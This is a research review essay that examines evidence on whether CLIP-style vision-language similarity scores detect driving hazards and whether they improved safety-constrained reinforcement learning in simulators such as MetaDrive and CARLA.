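People don't see accidents coming that early. Goldshmidt and colleagues asked ten annotators with defensive-driving certificates when they would have reacted to 726 collisions, and the median was 1.70 seconds before impact. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) counts an alarm as false if it comes before the first visible sign of trouble. In its two datasets, that sign appeared on average 1.86 and 1.66 seconds before the accident. If DAD is similar, many of MobileCLIP's warnings came before any visible sign of trouble.

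Avena and colleagues also plot the accident score over time, averaged over the accident clips only, and it rises gradually towards the accident. For comparison, they show a single accident-free clip, whose score stays near 0.2. We would need the average over all 301 accident-free clips to know whether the rise is specific to accidents.

The average precision compares accident clips with normal clips, but these can differ in more than danger. *VAGNet* (2026) describes an extreme case in another dataset, CCD, where the accident clips are mostly low-quality YouTube videos and the normal clips are high-quality recordings. Many methods have an average precision above 99% on CCD, probably because they can distinguish the clips by recording quality. There is no evidence of such a flaw in DAD, but differences in street traffic or camera position between its accident and normal clips could have a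 milder effect.

Goldshmidt and colleagues reviewed DAD's 165 accident clips and found that 150 showed accidents that didn't involve the car with the camera and 13 showed accidents that did. They dropped the other two because the collision came too early. A good result on DAD therefore mostly means recognising that somebody in view is about to crash, but a driving policy needs to know whether its own car is about to crash. Avena and colleagues didn't test this separately. When Goldshmidt and colleagues counted just the accidents that involved the camera car, DSTA's AUC on DAD was only 0.59.

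The footage does contain the information, though. A video model that Goldshmidt and colleagues trained on 1,500 labelled dashcam videos scored an AUC of 0.88 on the same videos on which DSTA scored 0.54.

### Does the score rise before contact?

The same question is easier to study in a simulator. *Seeing Before Colliding*, the first paper on VLM-Safe-RL, illustrates its central claim with a single drive on the race track. In that drive, the danger score rises several steps before the car touches anything. Tetteh and Fleming also report a rank correlation of 0.19 between binned danger scores and the probability of a collision.

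In September 2026, Tetteh and Fleming tested the claim on many drives. They used one set of policies trained without CLIP and one trained with it, with 180 episodes each on the most crowded level. For every step without contact, they checked whether a contact followed within the next 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps (40 steps are 1.6 seconds). For each set of policies and each time window, they then calculated how well each of four CLIP signals separated the steps that a contact followed from the others, using both raw values and values standardised within each episode, for a total of 96 AUCs.

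All 96 values were between 0.149 and 0.497. As a control, Tetteh and Fleming used the number of steps since the start of the episode, which contains no information about the road except that contacts tend to come late. The control's values ranged from 0.512 to 0.614.

| Signal | Expected change before contact | AUC, raw | AUC, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger score | Rise | 0.199–0.452 | 0.348–0.462 |
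| Safety score | Fall | 0.149–0.398 | 0.322–0.465 |
| Prompt margin | Fall | 0.173–0.320 | 0.356–0.493 |
| Confidence gate | Fall, if it follows the margin | 0.172–0.320 | 0.371–0.497 |

Tetteh and Fleming correctly conclude that no CLIP signal rises before contact, but only the danger score was supposed to rise. A working safety score should fall as a crash approaches, which would give it an AUC below 0.5 in this test. The count of 96 therefore overstates the failure. The danger score did fail, since it was lower before contact for both sets of policies at every horizon.

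Tetteh and Fleming also calculated the AUCs in reverse, treating a low score as the warning. Of the 96 reversed AUCs, 66 were higher than the AUC for the step number. They had decided before the analysis that an AUC of at least 0.60 for the standardised gate at 20 or 40 steps would count as evidence of anticipation, but the reversed AUC at those horizons was no higher than 0.581. Judging by the table, the same gate must have reached 0.629 at some shorter horizon, and the safety score must have reached 0.678 at some horizon. These values are modest, but they suggest that something in the image changes before a contact.

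The danger score doesn't seem to respond to the moment of contact. Its rank correlation with the simulator's cost was nearly the same whether the cost came 10 steps before the score or 20 steps after it, at about −0.07 for the policies trained with CLIP and −0.35 for the others. If the score gave warning of contact, it should correlate most strongly with the cost a few steps later. The flat correlation suggests that whole episodes, or long stretches of them, combine low danger scores with many contacts. That would also explain why standardising within episodes moved the AUCs closer to 0.5.

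### Scoring drivers who never receive the score

*It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, October 2026) audits what the prompt margin and the confidence gate measure. It used policies that had trained and driven without either signal and scored their frames afterwards, because a policy that receives the score learns to avoid some contacts and not others. That would make it hard to tell what the score had detected.

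The first analysis covered three such policies, 180 episodes and 130 contacts. A contact counted only if there had been no other contact in the previous 20 steps. Tetteh and Fleming compared the gate value 5, 10 and 15 steps (0.2 to 0.6 seconds) before each contact with its value at a placebo, a moment from the same episode with no contact nearby. Comparing moments within an episode removes differences between drivers and between parts of the dataset. The rising dashcam curve lacks this kind of control.

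The gate was 0.160 lower before contact, or about 0.8 standard deviations of its variation within an episode. The fall began about 20 steps before contact and then stayed roughly constant instead of getting steeper as the car came closer, which is odd for a collision warning.

Closeness to a barrier explains little of the gate's fall before a contact. Tetteh and Fleming compared each moment before a contact with contact-free moments when the nearest hazard was at a similar distance. In other versions of the test, they also matched the hazard's direction or the time until the car would reach it. The difference in the gate stayed between 0.131 and 0.153 in all five versions.

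One proposed explanation is that the score measures how much a frame resembles the scene that all eight prompts describe, a racing car on a track. When the car turns towards the edge of the track, less of the track is in view, so the frame is less similar to every prompt. This often happens before a crash, but it can also happen with no obstacle in view. If the score detected hazards, it should respond most strongly when an obstacle is close, and similarity to the collision prompts should change more than similarity to the others.

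The distance results seem to favour scene resemblance as the explanation. For the three policies with recorded hazard positions, the gate fell by 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was in the farthest third of distances, but by only 0.34 when it was in the nearest third, with an interval from a fall of 1.07 to a rise of 0.33. The gate fell by 1.80 when no hazard lay within 45 degrees of straight ahead, and by 0.79 when one did. Tetteh and Fleming did not test the differences between these groups, and the 1.80 figure comes from only eight episodes.

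I find the distance result hard to interpret. All of these moments are at most 0.6 seconds before a contact, so nearly all should be close to a hazard. Yet 44 episodes contributed moments from the farthest third, more than 0.93 distance units away, and only 38 from the nearest. In the September evaluation, even the most active policy travelled an average of 6.9 units in a whole episode, or about 0.1 units in 15 steps. If both papers use the same units, either these cars were moving much faster than usual or the recorded distance isn't the gap to the thing they hit. It might be measured to the centre of a long barrier, for instance. The tests with different prompts don't have this problem.

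### What happens when the prompts change

Tetteh and Fleming kept the frames and the contacts fixed and replaced the four safe prompts. Here is how the average similarity to each set of prompts changed before contact, in standard deviations:

| Prompts | Example | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | "the car is driving efficiently without collisions" | −0.53 | −0.87 to −0.19 |
| Negated | "the car is not driving efficiently and is colliding" | −0.51 | −0.84 to −0.17 |
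| Absurd | "the racecar is made of cheese" | −0.36 | −0.73 to 0.00 |
| Unrelated | "a bowl of fruit on a wooden table" | +0.44 | +0.03 to +0.86 |
| Danger (original) | "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" | −0.23 | −0.55 to +0.10 |

The negated prompts produced almost the same results as the originals. The model may still recognise safe driving, since CLIP has trouble with negation and could have ignored the word "not".

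The absurd prompts are a better test because they don't mention safety. Similarity to them also seems to fall before contact, though the interval just reaches zero. Similarity to fruit bowls and sleeping cats rises. This is hard to explain as hazard detection, but easy if the frame is becoming less like a picture of a racing car on a track.

The individual prompts show the same pattern. Across nine policies, the clearest falls were for "off the track and unsafe" (−0.53), "centered on the track" (−0.43) and "driving in the wrong direction" (−0.34). The first and third are danger prompts, so their scores should have risen. The two prompts that mention a collision without describing the track changed less, and their intervals included zero. Three of the four safe prompts describe the car's position on the track or racing line, compared with one or two of the danger prompts. This may be why the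 safe average falls more, which lowers the margin.

Tetteh and Fleming also built a score with no safe or danger side by averaging the text vectors of all eight prompts. This average fell by 0.42 standard deviations before contact, 73% as much as the original margin, which fell by 0.58. The two scores fell at the same time, but they are different measurements, and the average has nothing to do with the contrast between safety and danger. Whatever all eight prompts share cancels out of the margin, so the shared content can't be the source of 73% of the margin's fall. The similarities they report between the prompts give a cosine of about −0.02 between the margin's direction and the shared direction, which puts the two almost at right angles.

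The grouping into safe and danger prompts appears to have some effect. There are 70 ways to split eight prompts into two groups of four, and the original split had the third-largest fall (*p* = 0.043). But the evidence may be weaker, because the analysis seems to have used the unsigned gate rather than the signed margin. With the signed margin, swapping the two groups would turn every fall into an equal rise, so the average over all 70 splits would be zero, but the reported average is −0.113. With the unsigned gate, swapping the groups doesn't change the result, so the 70 splits form 35 identical pairs. The original then ranks second of 35, with a *p* of about 0.057.

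The margin, which uses CLIP's text vectors, changed much more before contact than four text-free measures of how unusual an image vector is. However, pixel variance fell about half as much as the margin, and edge density about 60% as much. With three policies, the margin's advantage over these two measures wasn't statistically clear. A large part of the signal might therefore come from something as simple as a plain wall filling more of the picture.

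### A danger score that does rise

So far, all the audit's results come from ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP. Its text encoder barely separates safe prompts from danger prompts. The average cosine between a safe and a danger prompt is 0.883, the same as between two safe prompts. The average safe vector and the average danger vector are only about 16 degrees apart, so an image that moves away from one usually moves away from the other.

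In the larger ViT-L/14, the angle is about 24 degrees. Tetteh and Fleming compared the two models on the same frames and added Qwen2-VL-7B, a generative model that answers questions about images. They asked it whether the image showed what a prompt described and used the probability of "yes". They also tried replacing the eight prompts with two labels, "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision". These are the changes before contact in standard deviations, and an asterisk means that the 95% interval excludes zero:

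| Model | Prompts | Safe | Danger | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Eight | −0.53* | −0.23 | −0.85* |
| ViT-L/14 | Eight | +0.14 | +0.84* | −0.71* |
| ViT-B/32 | Two labels | −0.18 | +0.39* | −0.69* |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Two labels | −0.41* | +0.23 | −0.35* |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Eight | −0.59* | +0.29* | −0.52* |

ViT-L/14's danger score behaves as a danger score should, and it is the audit's best evidence for hazard detection. Its rise was also the most reliable. Tetteh and Fleming repeated the comparison with 200 different random choices of placebo moments, and the interval for ViT-L/14 excluded zero every time. The interval for Qwen2-VL-7B excluded zero in 72% of the repetitions with eight prompts and 51% with two labels.

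Tetteh and Fleming attribute the rises mainly to how far apart the text vectors are. That is plausible, but separation can't be the whole explanation. The two labels in ViT-B/32 have a cosine of 0.846, so they are farther apart than the two group averages in ViT-L/14, at 0.913, yet the danger score rose less than half as much with the labels. The labels also leave out the racing car and the track. If the original danger score fell because of scene resemblance, removing the scene from the prompts should stop the fall even without better separation. An experiment that mentioned the track in both labels could distinguish between these explanations.

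It's also unclear why the danger score rises in ViT-L/14, because Tetteh and Fleming ran the distance test and the tests with rewritten prompts only on ViT-B/32. The score could be rising because a barrier is close, or because the frame better fits "the racecar is off the track". Separate results for the four danger prompts would help. If the score for "about to crash into the barrier" rose most, and rose more near barriers than far from them, I would take that as good evidence that ViT-L/14 detects the hazard.

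A newer generative model may be no better at recognising hazards. *VLM-AutoDrive* (Bhat, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1 7B on real dashcam videos, and without further training it recognised almost none of the collisions. After it was trained on such videos, its F1 score for collisions, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.00 to 0.69.

### The same crash from four cameras

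Tetteh and Fleming replayed the simulated race-track episodes of ten policies with four cameras: the driver's view, a camera following the car, and a near and a far overhead camera. The driving and the contacts were identical in all four. They repeated this in two simpler tasks, CarButton1 and PointGoal1, where a "contact" means entering a marked hazard zone. The table gives the change before contact, again with an asterisk where the interval excludes zero.

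| Task | Driver's view | Following | Overhead, near | Overhead, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race track | −0.45* | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| CarButton1 | −0.22* | −0.15* | −0.22* | −0.12 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.58* | −0.36* |

On the race track, the fall is clear only in the driver's view. It is also smaller than it appeared in the first analysis, since the same measure was −0.80 with three policies and −0.45 with ten. Tetteh and Fleming wrongly predicted that the driver's view would also be the informative one in the other two tasks. In PointGoal1, only the overhead cameras showed a fall.

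A plausible explanation for why the driver's view did worse than the overhead view is that PointGoal1's hazards are flat discs on the floor, almost invisible from the driver's seat but obvious from above. A test of this explanation made the hazards 30 times as tall, which changed the pictures without changing the driving. If visibility were the reason, the driver's view should have gained on the overhead view. It gained only 0.08 standard deviations, with an interval from a gain of 0.39 to a loss of 0.23. This result doesn't support the explanation, but the interval is too wide to rule out a moderate effect.

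The camera results are consistent with the scene-resemblance explanation, because a view from above looks unlike the usual photographs with captions about racing cars. They don't rule out hazard detection in the driver's view, since CLIP might recognise an approaching barrier from the driver's seat but not from the air. ViT-L/14 also kept its advantage in the driver's view, but its result for the near overhead camera went in the opposite direction, and Tetteh and Fleming can't explain the reversal.

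In MetaDrive, the audit found no clear change at any of 51 time points around 416 contacts. *Seeing Before Colliding* had described the MetaDrive images as coming from a dashboard camera, but according to the audit, the system used a view from above. The lack of a signal fits a later training experiment in which a constant gate did about as well as the real one.

### Weighing the two explanations

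For ViT-B/32 with the original eight prompts, I think scene resemblance is clearly a better explanation than hazard recognition. Scores for two of the danger prompts fall when they should rise, nonsense about a racing car gives a similar result to the safe prompts, and scores for unrelated prompts move in the opposite direction. The distance test also supports this explanation, but it adds little evidence until someone explains how cars can be so far from a hazard half a second before touching one.

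A small study of real traffic cameras gives some independent support. Thakur and Talele (2026), in *A Modular Zero-Shot Pipeline for Accident Detection, Localization, and Classification*, used CLIP ViT-B/32 to sort accidents into five types. The model labelled all ten head-on collisions in a simulated sample as "T-bone", where one car hits the side of another, and it chose "rear-end" for only 23 of 2,027 real videos. Thakur and Talele suspect that CLIP responds to the scene layout and camera angle instead of the collision. Their evidence is weak because they didn't have the true labels for the real videos, and because a separate step chose which frames CLIP received. That step was often wrong about the time of the accident, so some frames may not have shown a collision.

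The two explanations can also overlap. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, the barrier fills the view as the track disappears, so a score that falls because the track is disappearing depends indirectly on the barrier. This is useful as long as barriers are what hides the track. But the score would also fall during a harmless turn towards an empty verge, and it might not fall when a car is stopped in the middle of a clearly visible track.

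The question is still open for larger encoders, because the audit covers three models and many of its intervals are wide. But even if ViT-L/14 detects hazards, a rise of 0.84 standard deviations is a weak alarm when contacts are rare. The 20 steps before each of the 130 contacts make up about 1.4% of the 180,000 frames. Suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the rise lasts for all 20 steps. An alarm set to catch half of those frames would also go off on about 20% of the others, and only about 3.5% of its alarms would be right. Platt scaling could make the reported probability match that 3.5%, but it would have to be fitted separately for each camera, because the race-track results give no reason to expect the same relationship between score and danger from another angle.

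## What happened when such scores were used to train driving policies?

In June 2026, Tetteh and Fleming reported that CLIP scores had made a simulated car safer. On the Medium setting of the traffic simulator MetaDrive, the catastrophe rate (the share of episodes whose cost exceeds four times the budget) fell from 41% to 26%. They credited the danger score with tightening the safety constraint before collisions piled up. In September, with new training runs and a new evaluation, Tetteh and Fleming found no detectable change on Medium, an improvement on Hard and a large deterioration on Easy:

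| Setting | June: without CLIP | June: with CLIP | September: without CLIP | September: with CLIP | 95% interval for the September change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 30% | 35% | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 41% | 26% | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 33% | 31% | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Car reaching a goal | 7.5% | 5.0% | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

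The columns without CLIP use PPO-Lagrangian, and those with CLIP use VLM-Safe-RL with its confidence gate.

The June paper attributed the benefit on Medium to merging cars being visible several steps ahead, which gives CLIP time to react. It attributed the lack of benefit on Hard to the gate being nearly always open and the multiplier settling at bad values. Three months later, the benefit appeared on Hard but not on Medium, so the original difference was probably noise.

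### What changed in the evaluation

MetaDrive numbers its scenarios. The evaluation code divides the requested number by the size of the scenario pool and uses the remainder. With a pool of 100, test scenarios 10,000 to 10,019 therefore become scenarios 0 to 19, which belong to the training pool. Tetteh and Fleming noticed this in June and announced a fix, which was to enlarge the pool to 10,000. But 10,000 divided by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of 0, so the test still used scenarios 0 to 19. (The September paper attributes the fall from 41% to 26% to the old pool of 100, so the two papers disagree about whether the fix was even in place.)

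The September evaluation has the same overlap, and Tetteh and Fleming now describe the results as performance on the training distribution. The larger pool may still have reduced the number of test scenarios that a policy had already met. A training run of a million steps contains at least 1,000 episodes. With scenarios drawn at random from a pool of 10,000, a policy trained for 1,000 full-length episodes would have met about one in ten of the test scenarios, compared with practically all of them for a pool of 100. Nobody recorded which scenarios came up in training, so the real overlap is unknown.

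Traffic was a separate problem, because MetaDrive generates new traffic at every reset, whatever the scenario number. Two policies tested on the same scenario therefore drove on the same map among different cars. Tetteh and Fleming's October paper describes a check in which one policy drove the same scenario twice, and the two drives differed at all 1,000 steps. With random traffic switched off, the drives were identical. The old evaluation also reused one simulator for many episodes, which let each episode affect the next. The September protocol fixes the traffic, starts a new simulator for each episode and runs 50 episodes per policy instead of 20.

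The intervals changed too. June's interval for Medium, a fall of 5 to 26 points, appears to treat 100 episodes per method as independent, although they came from only five policies. September's intervals were calculated by resampling whole training runs. This matters because a single run can change the result. In one pair of September runs on Medium with the same random seed, the catastrophe rate was 6% without CLIP and 40% with it. The other four pairs averaged 31% without CLIP and 25% with it. Including the first pair turns an apparent improvement into a slight deterioration, and five runs per method are too few to tell which result is typical.

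The policies and the numbers of episodes were also different in September, and Tetteh and Fleming say the comparison can't isolate one cause of the reversal.

### How solid is the improvement on Hard?

Each method was run ten times on Hard, and CLIP had the lower catastrophe rate in nine of the ten matched pairs, which is decent evidence of a real difference.

The size of the change is less certain. When Tetteh and Fleming accidentally repeated the configuration with five more runs per setting, the catastrophe rate on Hard was 27.6%, compared with 19.4% in the original runs. Pooling all 15 runs gives 22.1% and reduces the improvement from 12.2 points to 9.5. On Easy, pooling gives 28.0%, still twice the rate without CLIP, though the rate without CLIP comes from only three runs.

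Two other sets of prompts gave similar results: 22.2% and 20.4% on Hard, and 26.0% and 23.3% on Easy. These results are weaker confirmation than they seem because every comparison used the same runs without CLIP. If those runs did unusually badly on Hard and unusually well on Easy by chance, all three sets of prompts would show the same pattern.

The policies may also have become safer by doing less. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes on Hard had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it. Little happened in most of these drives. Excluding them reduces the gap in catastrophe rates from 12.2 points to about 6 (27.2% with CLIP and 33.3% without it). The comparison is crude because it excludes only collision-free episodes, but it suggests that passivity could account for about half of the improvement.

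The improvement also didn't show up in the training costs. In the last epoch on Hard, the average cost per episode was 43.8 with CLIP and 40.9 without, both far above the budget of 25. During training, the traffic is random and the policies choose actions with some randomness. In the evaluation, with fixed traffic and no randomness in the actions, the average was 105 with CLIP and 150 without.

### A return made of similarity scores

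Tetteh and Fleming claimed in June that, on the race track, only VLM-Safe-RL with the gate combined a substantial return with a cost within budget in most runs. Its return was 31.8, while the constrained methods without CLIP had returns below 1. Tetteh and Fleming took those low returns as a sign that the other policies had met the budget by hardly driving.

The logged return included the CLIP bonus. When Tetteh and Fleming evaluated the same method on the plain race track in September, the claimed advantage in return disappeared. The method's return was 0.06, against 0.055 for the most closely matched policies without CLIP. Those policies also had about half the cost (10.7 against 22.1), but one side of the comparison has only two runs, so it doesn't show that CLIP made the policies worse.

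In 1,000 evaluation episodes from 20 runs, no policy reached the first of the track's seven goals, which is worth 10 points. Low cost on this track is therefore poor evidence of safe driving. Unconstrained PPO travelled 5.7 distance units per episode at a cost of 342, while the gated method travelled 2.3 units at a cost of 16.

Another June finding disappears when the bonus is subtracted. Tetteh and Fleming had reported that separating the safe and danger scores, instead of putting all prompts through one softmax, gave the largest gain of any change in representation, raising the return from 21.6 to 63.9. The bonus accounts for 21.3 of the first number and 63.6 of the second. Without it, the return is 0.34 with the softmax and 0.24 with separate scores, so the two formulas rewarded much the same driving at different rates.

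### What reached the multiplier

The June paper's main idea was to add a term based on the CLIP danger score to the update of the multiplier that weights cost. At the recorded average score, this term is only 0.00124, so the car has to avoid about one more step of contact every 800 episodes.

The optimiser further reduced the CLIP term's effect. Training updated the multiplier with Adam, which divides each step by the typical size of recent steps, so the first update depends only on whether the cost is over or under budget. In two runs on MetaDrive Hard, the cost was over budget by 45 and by 150, and the multiplier moved from 0.001 to 0.036 in both. The CLIP term could substantially change such an update only by pushing a cost that was under budget over it. Tetteh and Fleming checked 8,572 epochs from 189 runs, and this never happened where the cost differed from the budget. The median difference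 between cost and budget was 15.2, about 12,000 times the CLIP term. When they replayed the updates without CLIP, the multiplier changed by at most 0.00036 in any run.

In June, Tetteh and Fleming presented a graph showing that the multiplier rose faster with the CLIP term, which they took as direct evidence of anticipation. In the September comparison, the average multipliers with and without the term never differed by more than 0.029, and the multiplier was higher with the term in some runs and lower in others. The final training costs were 40.2 with the term and 40.7 without it.

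The weight on the danger score would have to be about 120, instead of 0.01, to match the median difference of 15.2. Because the score hardly varies, using that weight would be much like setting the budget to 10.

The multiplier receives only an average over an epoch of 20,000 steps, which discards the timing of any warning, so no weight would make this update anticipate collisions. Suppose an epoch contains 40 collisions, and a perfect detector outputs 1 during the second (25 steps) before each collision and 0 otherwise. Its average is 40 × 25/20,000, or 0.05. A useless detector that outputs 1 during the second *after* each collision has the same average.

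The multiplier is also a single number for the whole track. Raising it increases the penalty for every collision in the next policy update, but doesn't identify which bend or steering movement came before the crash. Training can use a warning only if it is linked to the step at which it occurred. The reward bonus is applied at each step, so it is the more plausible source of any effect on the policy.

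### Replacing the gate with a constant

In October, Tetteh and Fleming tested whether the improvement on MetaDrive Hard depended on the gate responding to the camera image. The multiplier played no part in this experiment, since CLIP only affected the reward bonus. They compared four kinds of training and evaluated every policy on 200 episodes:

| Gate on the reward bonus | Training runs | Catastrophe rate | Share of episodes over budget |
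|---|---|---|---|
| No CLIP bonus | 10 | 0.281 | 0.353 |
| Real gate, current frame | 10 | 0.192 | 0.239 |
| Constant, 0.850 | 15 | 0.176 | 0.217 |
| Gate values replayed from another episode | 15 | 0.210 | 0.263 |

The constant is the gate's average over 600 drives by policies trained without CLIP. The replayed values rise and fall as smoothly as real ones but are unrelated to the car's current situation.

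Tetteh and Fleming chose one main comparison in advance, the constant gate against no CLIP. The constant gate lowered the catastrophe rate by 0.106 (*p* = 0.036), which is less than 0.133, the smallest true difference the experiment could reliably detect. Significant effects in an experiment of this size tend to be overestimates, so the true reduction may well be smaller. None of the secondary comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and no comparison involving the replayed gate had a *p*-value below 0.11.

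The constant gate's catastrophe rate was 0.016 lower than the real gate's (*p* = 0.71). A high *p*-value can mean that the experiment was too small to detect a difference, so this result doesn't show that the two gates work equally well. These figures imply a standard error of roughly 0.043, which gives a 95% interval from the real gate being about 7 percentage points better than the constant one to its being about 10 points worse. A 7-point advantage would be most of the improvement that the experiment was meant to explain.

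To show equivalence, one would have to set in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible, then show that all plausible values of the difference fall within that limit. With a limit of 3 points, this would take five to six times as many runs, even if the two groups turned out to have identical rates.

This was also a weak test of whether the real gate is useful. The gate was nearly always open on Hard, so replacing it with a constant 0.850 was a small change. A gate that varied more might have performed more differently from a constant, either better or worse.

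The experiment may also have left some visual information in the bonus. The bonus is the gate multiplied by the safety score, and the paper describes replacing only the gate. If the safety score still came from the current frame, the policies with a constant gate were still receiving visual information. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the gain can arise "without frame-dependent visual information", but showing this would require holding the safety score constant as well. Their narrower conclusion, that a better policy doesn't prove the scorer detects hazards, holds either way.

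The groups with no CLIP and with the real gate may not be new evidence. Their average costs were 142 and 103, close to the 150 and 105 from September, and both papers have ten runs of each kind, so these are probably the same policies tested on more episodes. If so, the 30 runs with constant and replayed gates are new, but the baseline is the same one the September result depended on.

### Similarity rewards in another simulator

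Comparisons from a different group also show how easily a similarity reward can produce a car that hardly drives. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, retrained several earlier methods in the driving simulator CARLA, in a small town with 20 each of cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. These are averages over three runs at the end of training:

| Method | Speed (km/h) | Routes completed per episode | Distance per episode (m) | Collision rate |
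|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for collisions only, no CLIP | 15.2 | 0.26 | 14 | 8% |
| VLM-SR | 1.5 | 0.51 | 53 | 2% |
| RoboCLIP | 11.1 | 0.73 | 130 | 10% |
| VLM-RM | 10.9 | 0.66 | 62 | 7% |
| LORD | 15.8 | 0.72 | 111 | 6% |
| VLM-RL | 22.5 | 2.77 | 807 | 41% |
| DriveVLM-RL | 23.1 | 3.97 | 1,347 | 19% |

VLM-SR gives a reward when the similarity to a goal sentence passes a threshold, and RoboCLIP gives one based on the average similarity over an episode. VLM-RM was used to train a simulated humanoid to kneel. None of the three was designed for driving.

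The first five methods have low collision rates because their cars covered so little ground. The car trained only on collision penalties had the same problem without any image model, so poor similarity scores can't fully explain it. A reward also has to encourage the car to drive, which VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL do by turning their scores into a target speed. The target speed may explain much of their lead, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the scores' quality.

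Huang and colleagues have a stake in the outcome. DriveVLM-RL is their new method and VLM-RL their previous one, and they ran all the competing methods themselves, in traffic they designed. The components that DriveVLM-RL adds are aimed at the kind of traffic they added. An object detector detects people, two-wheelers and animals. When it finds one, a generative model describes the risk over several frames, and CLIP compares the image with that description.

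DriveVLM-RL's strongest result is a collision rate of 19%, down from 41% with VLM-RL, even though the car drove farther. However, its reported number of collisions per kilometre was slightly higher, at 1.61 compared with 1.50. Dividing the average collision rate by the average distance instead gives 0.14 for DriveVLM-RL and 0.50 for VLM-RL. The reported figures may differ because they average the ratios from individual episodes, and a few very short episodes can change such an average a lot.

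Huang and colleagues also report that the car still learns to avoid collisions without an explicit collision penalty, and they attribute this to "semantic risk reasoning alone". But a collision ends the episode in their setup, and the other rewards are never negative, so a car that crashes loses any reward it would have earned afterwards. To separate the effect of this incentive from that of the image models, they would have to let episodes continue after a crash or compare with a reward that doesn't use the models.

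### Wrong levels, wrong rankings and wrong meanings

A similarity score can distort training if it is too high or too low overall, ranks situations in the wrong order, or measures something other than danger. These faults need different remedies, and the driving experiments show hints of all three.

The bonus on MetaDrive is nearly the same at every step. The safety score averaged 0.618 in one run on Hard. With a gate of 0.85, the bonus is 0.1 × 0.85 × 0.618, or about 0.05 per step and 53 over an episode of the maximum 1,000 steps. Neither a collision nor leaving the road ends an episode. If reaching the destination does, a slow car collects more bonus than a fast one. This would fit both the passive episodes and the good result with a constant gate, though it doesn't obviously explain the deterioration on Easy. Training some policies with a constant bonus of 0.05 and no image model would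 test the idea, but the October experiment had no such group.

Reinforcement learning makes ranking errors worse because the policy can learn to reach the states where they occur. A score might be too high on only one frame in a thousand when the car drives at random. But if the car can stay where the error occurs and receive a reward of 0.9 per step, compared with an average of 0.3 for real driving, a trained policy will stay there, and the false positive will affect nearly every frame. Researchers call this over-optimisation, meaning that the score keeps rising after it has stopped tracking the goal.

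The race track may be an example. With the recentred gate, which opens for unusual frames in either direction, a random driver should have an average gate value of about 0.3 if the margins follow a bell curve. The bonuses that Tetteh and Fleming logged for their five runs imply averages between 0.25 and 0.83. In the run at 0.83, the driver seems to have found a way to keep seeing unusual frames. It made almost no progress on the track, and its run was the only one of the five over budget in the last ten epochs, with a cost of 32.6. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one run and the run with the lowest gate values had the second-highest cost.

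**Noise.** Random errors are less dangerous than errors a policy can exploit, because they tend to average out. But in June, Tetteh and Fleming blamed noise for their worst results. On the race track with CPO, another constrained algorithm, adding the danger score directly to the cost gave a catastrophe rate of 20%, compared with 13% without CLIP. On an easier level, sending the score through the multiplier gave 47% with both PPO and CPO. They attributed this to noisy scores driving the multiplier up. But the September paper's list of settings shows no such multiplier for PPO or CPO, so this explanation can't be right unless the experiment added one. Plain PPO also has no cost constraint, and in September it had a catastrophe rate of 66% on the most crowded level without any CLIP score.

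The replayed gate from October is a cleaner test of noise because it keeps the gate's typical values but removes their connection to the road. The catastrophe rate was 0.210 with the replayed gate and 0.192 with the real one. The rate was therefore 1.8 percentage points higher without any of the gate's information about the current frame, but the experiment can't distinguish that difference from zero.

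A score can be at a sensible level and rank images consistently but still reward the wrong thing. A racing car parked in the middle of the track fits "the racecar is centered on the track" at least as well as a moving one, and a still image doesn't show how fast the car is going. Fitting the score to collision records wouldn't solve this, because a parked car is unlikely to crash. The reward also has to include progress, measured by the simulator rather than by CLIP.
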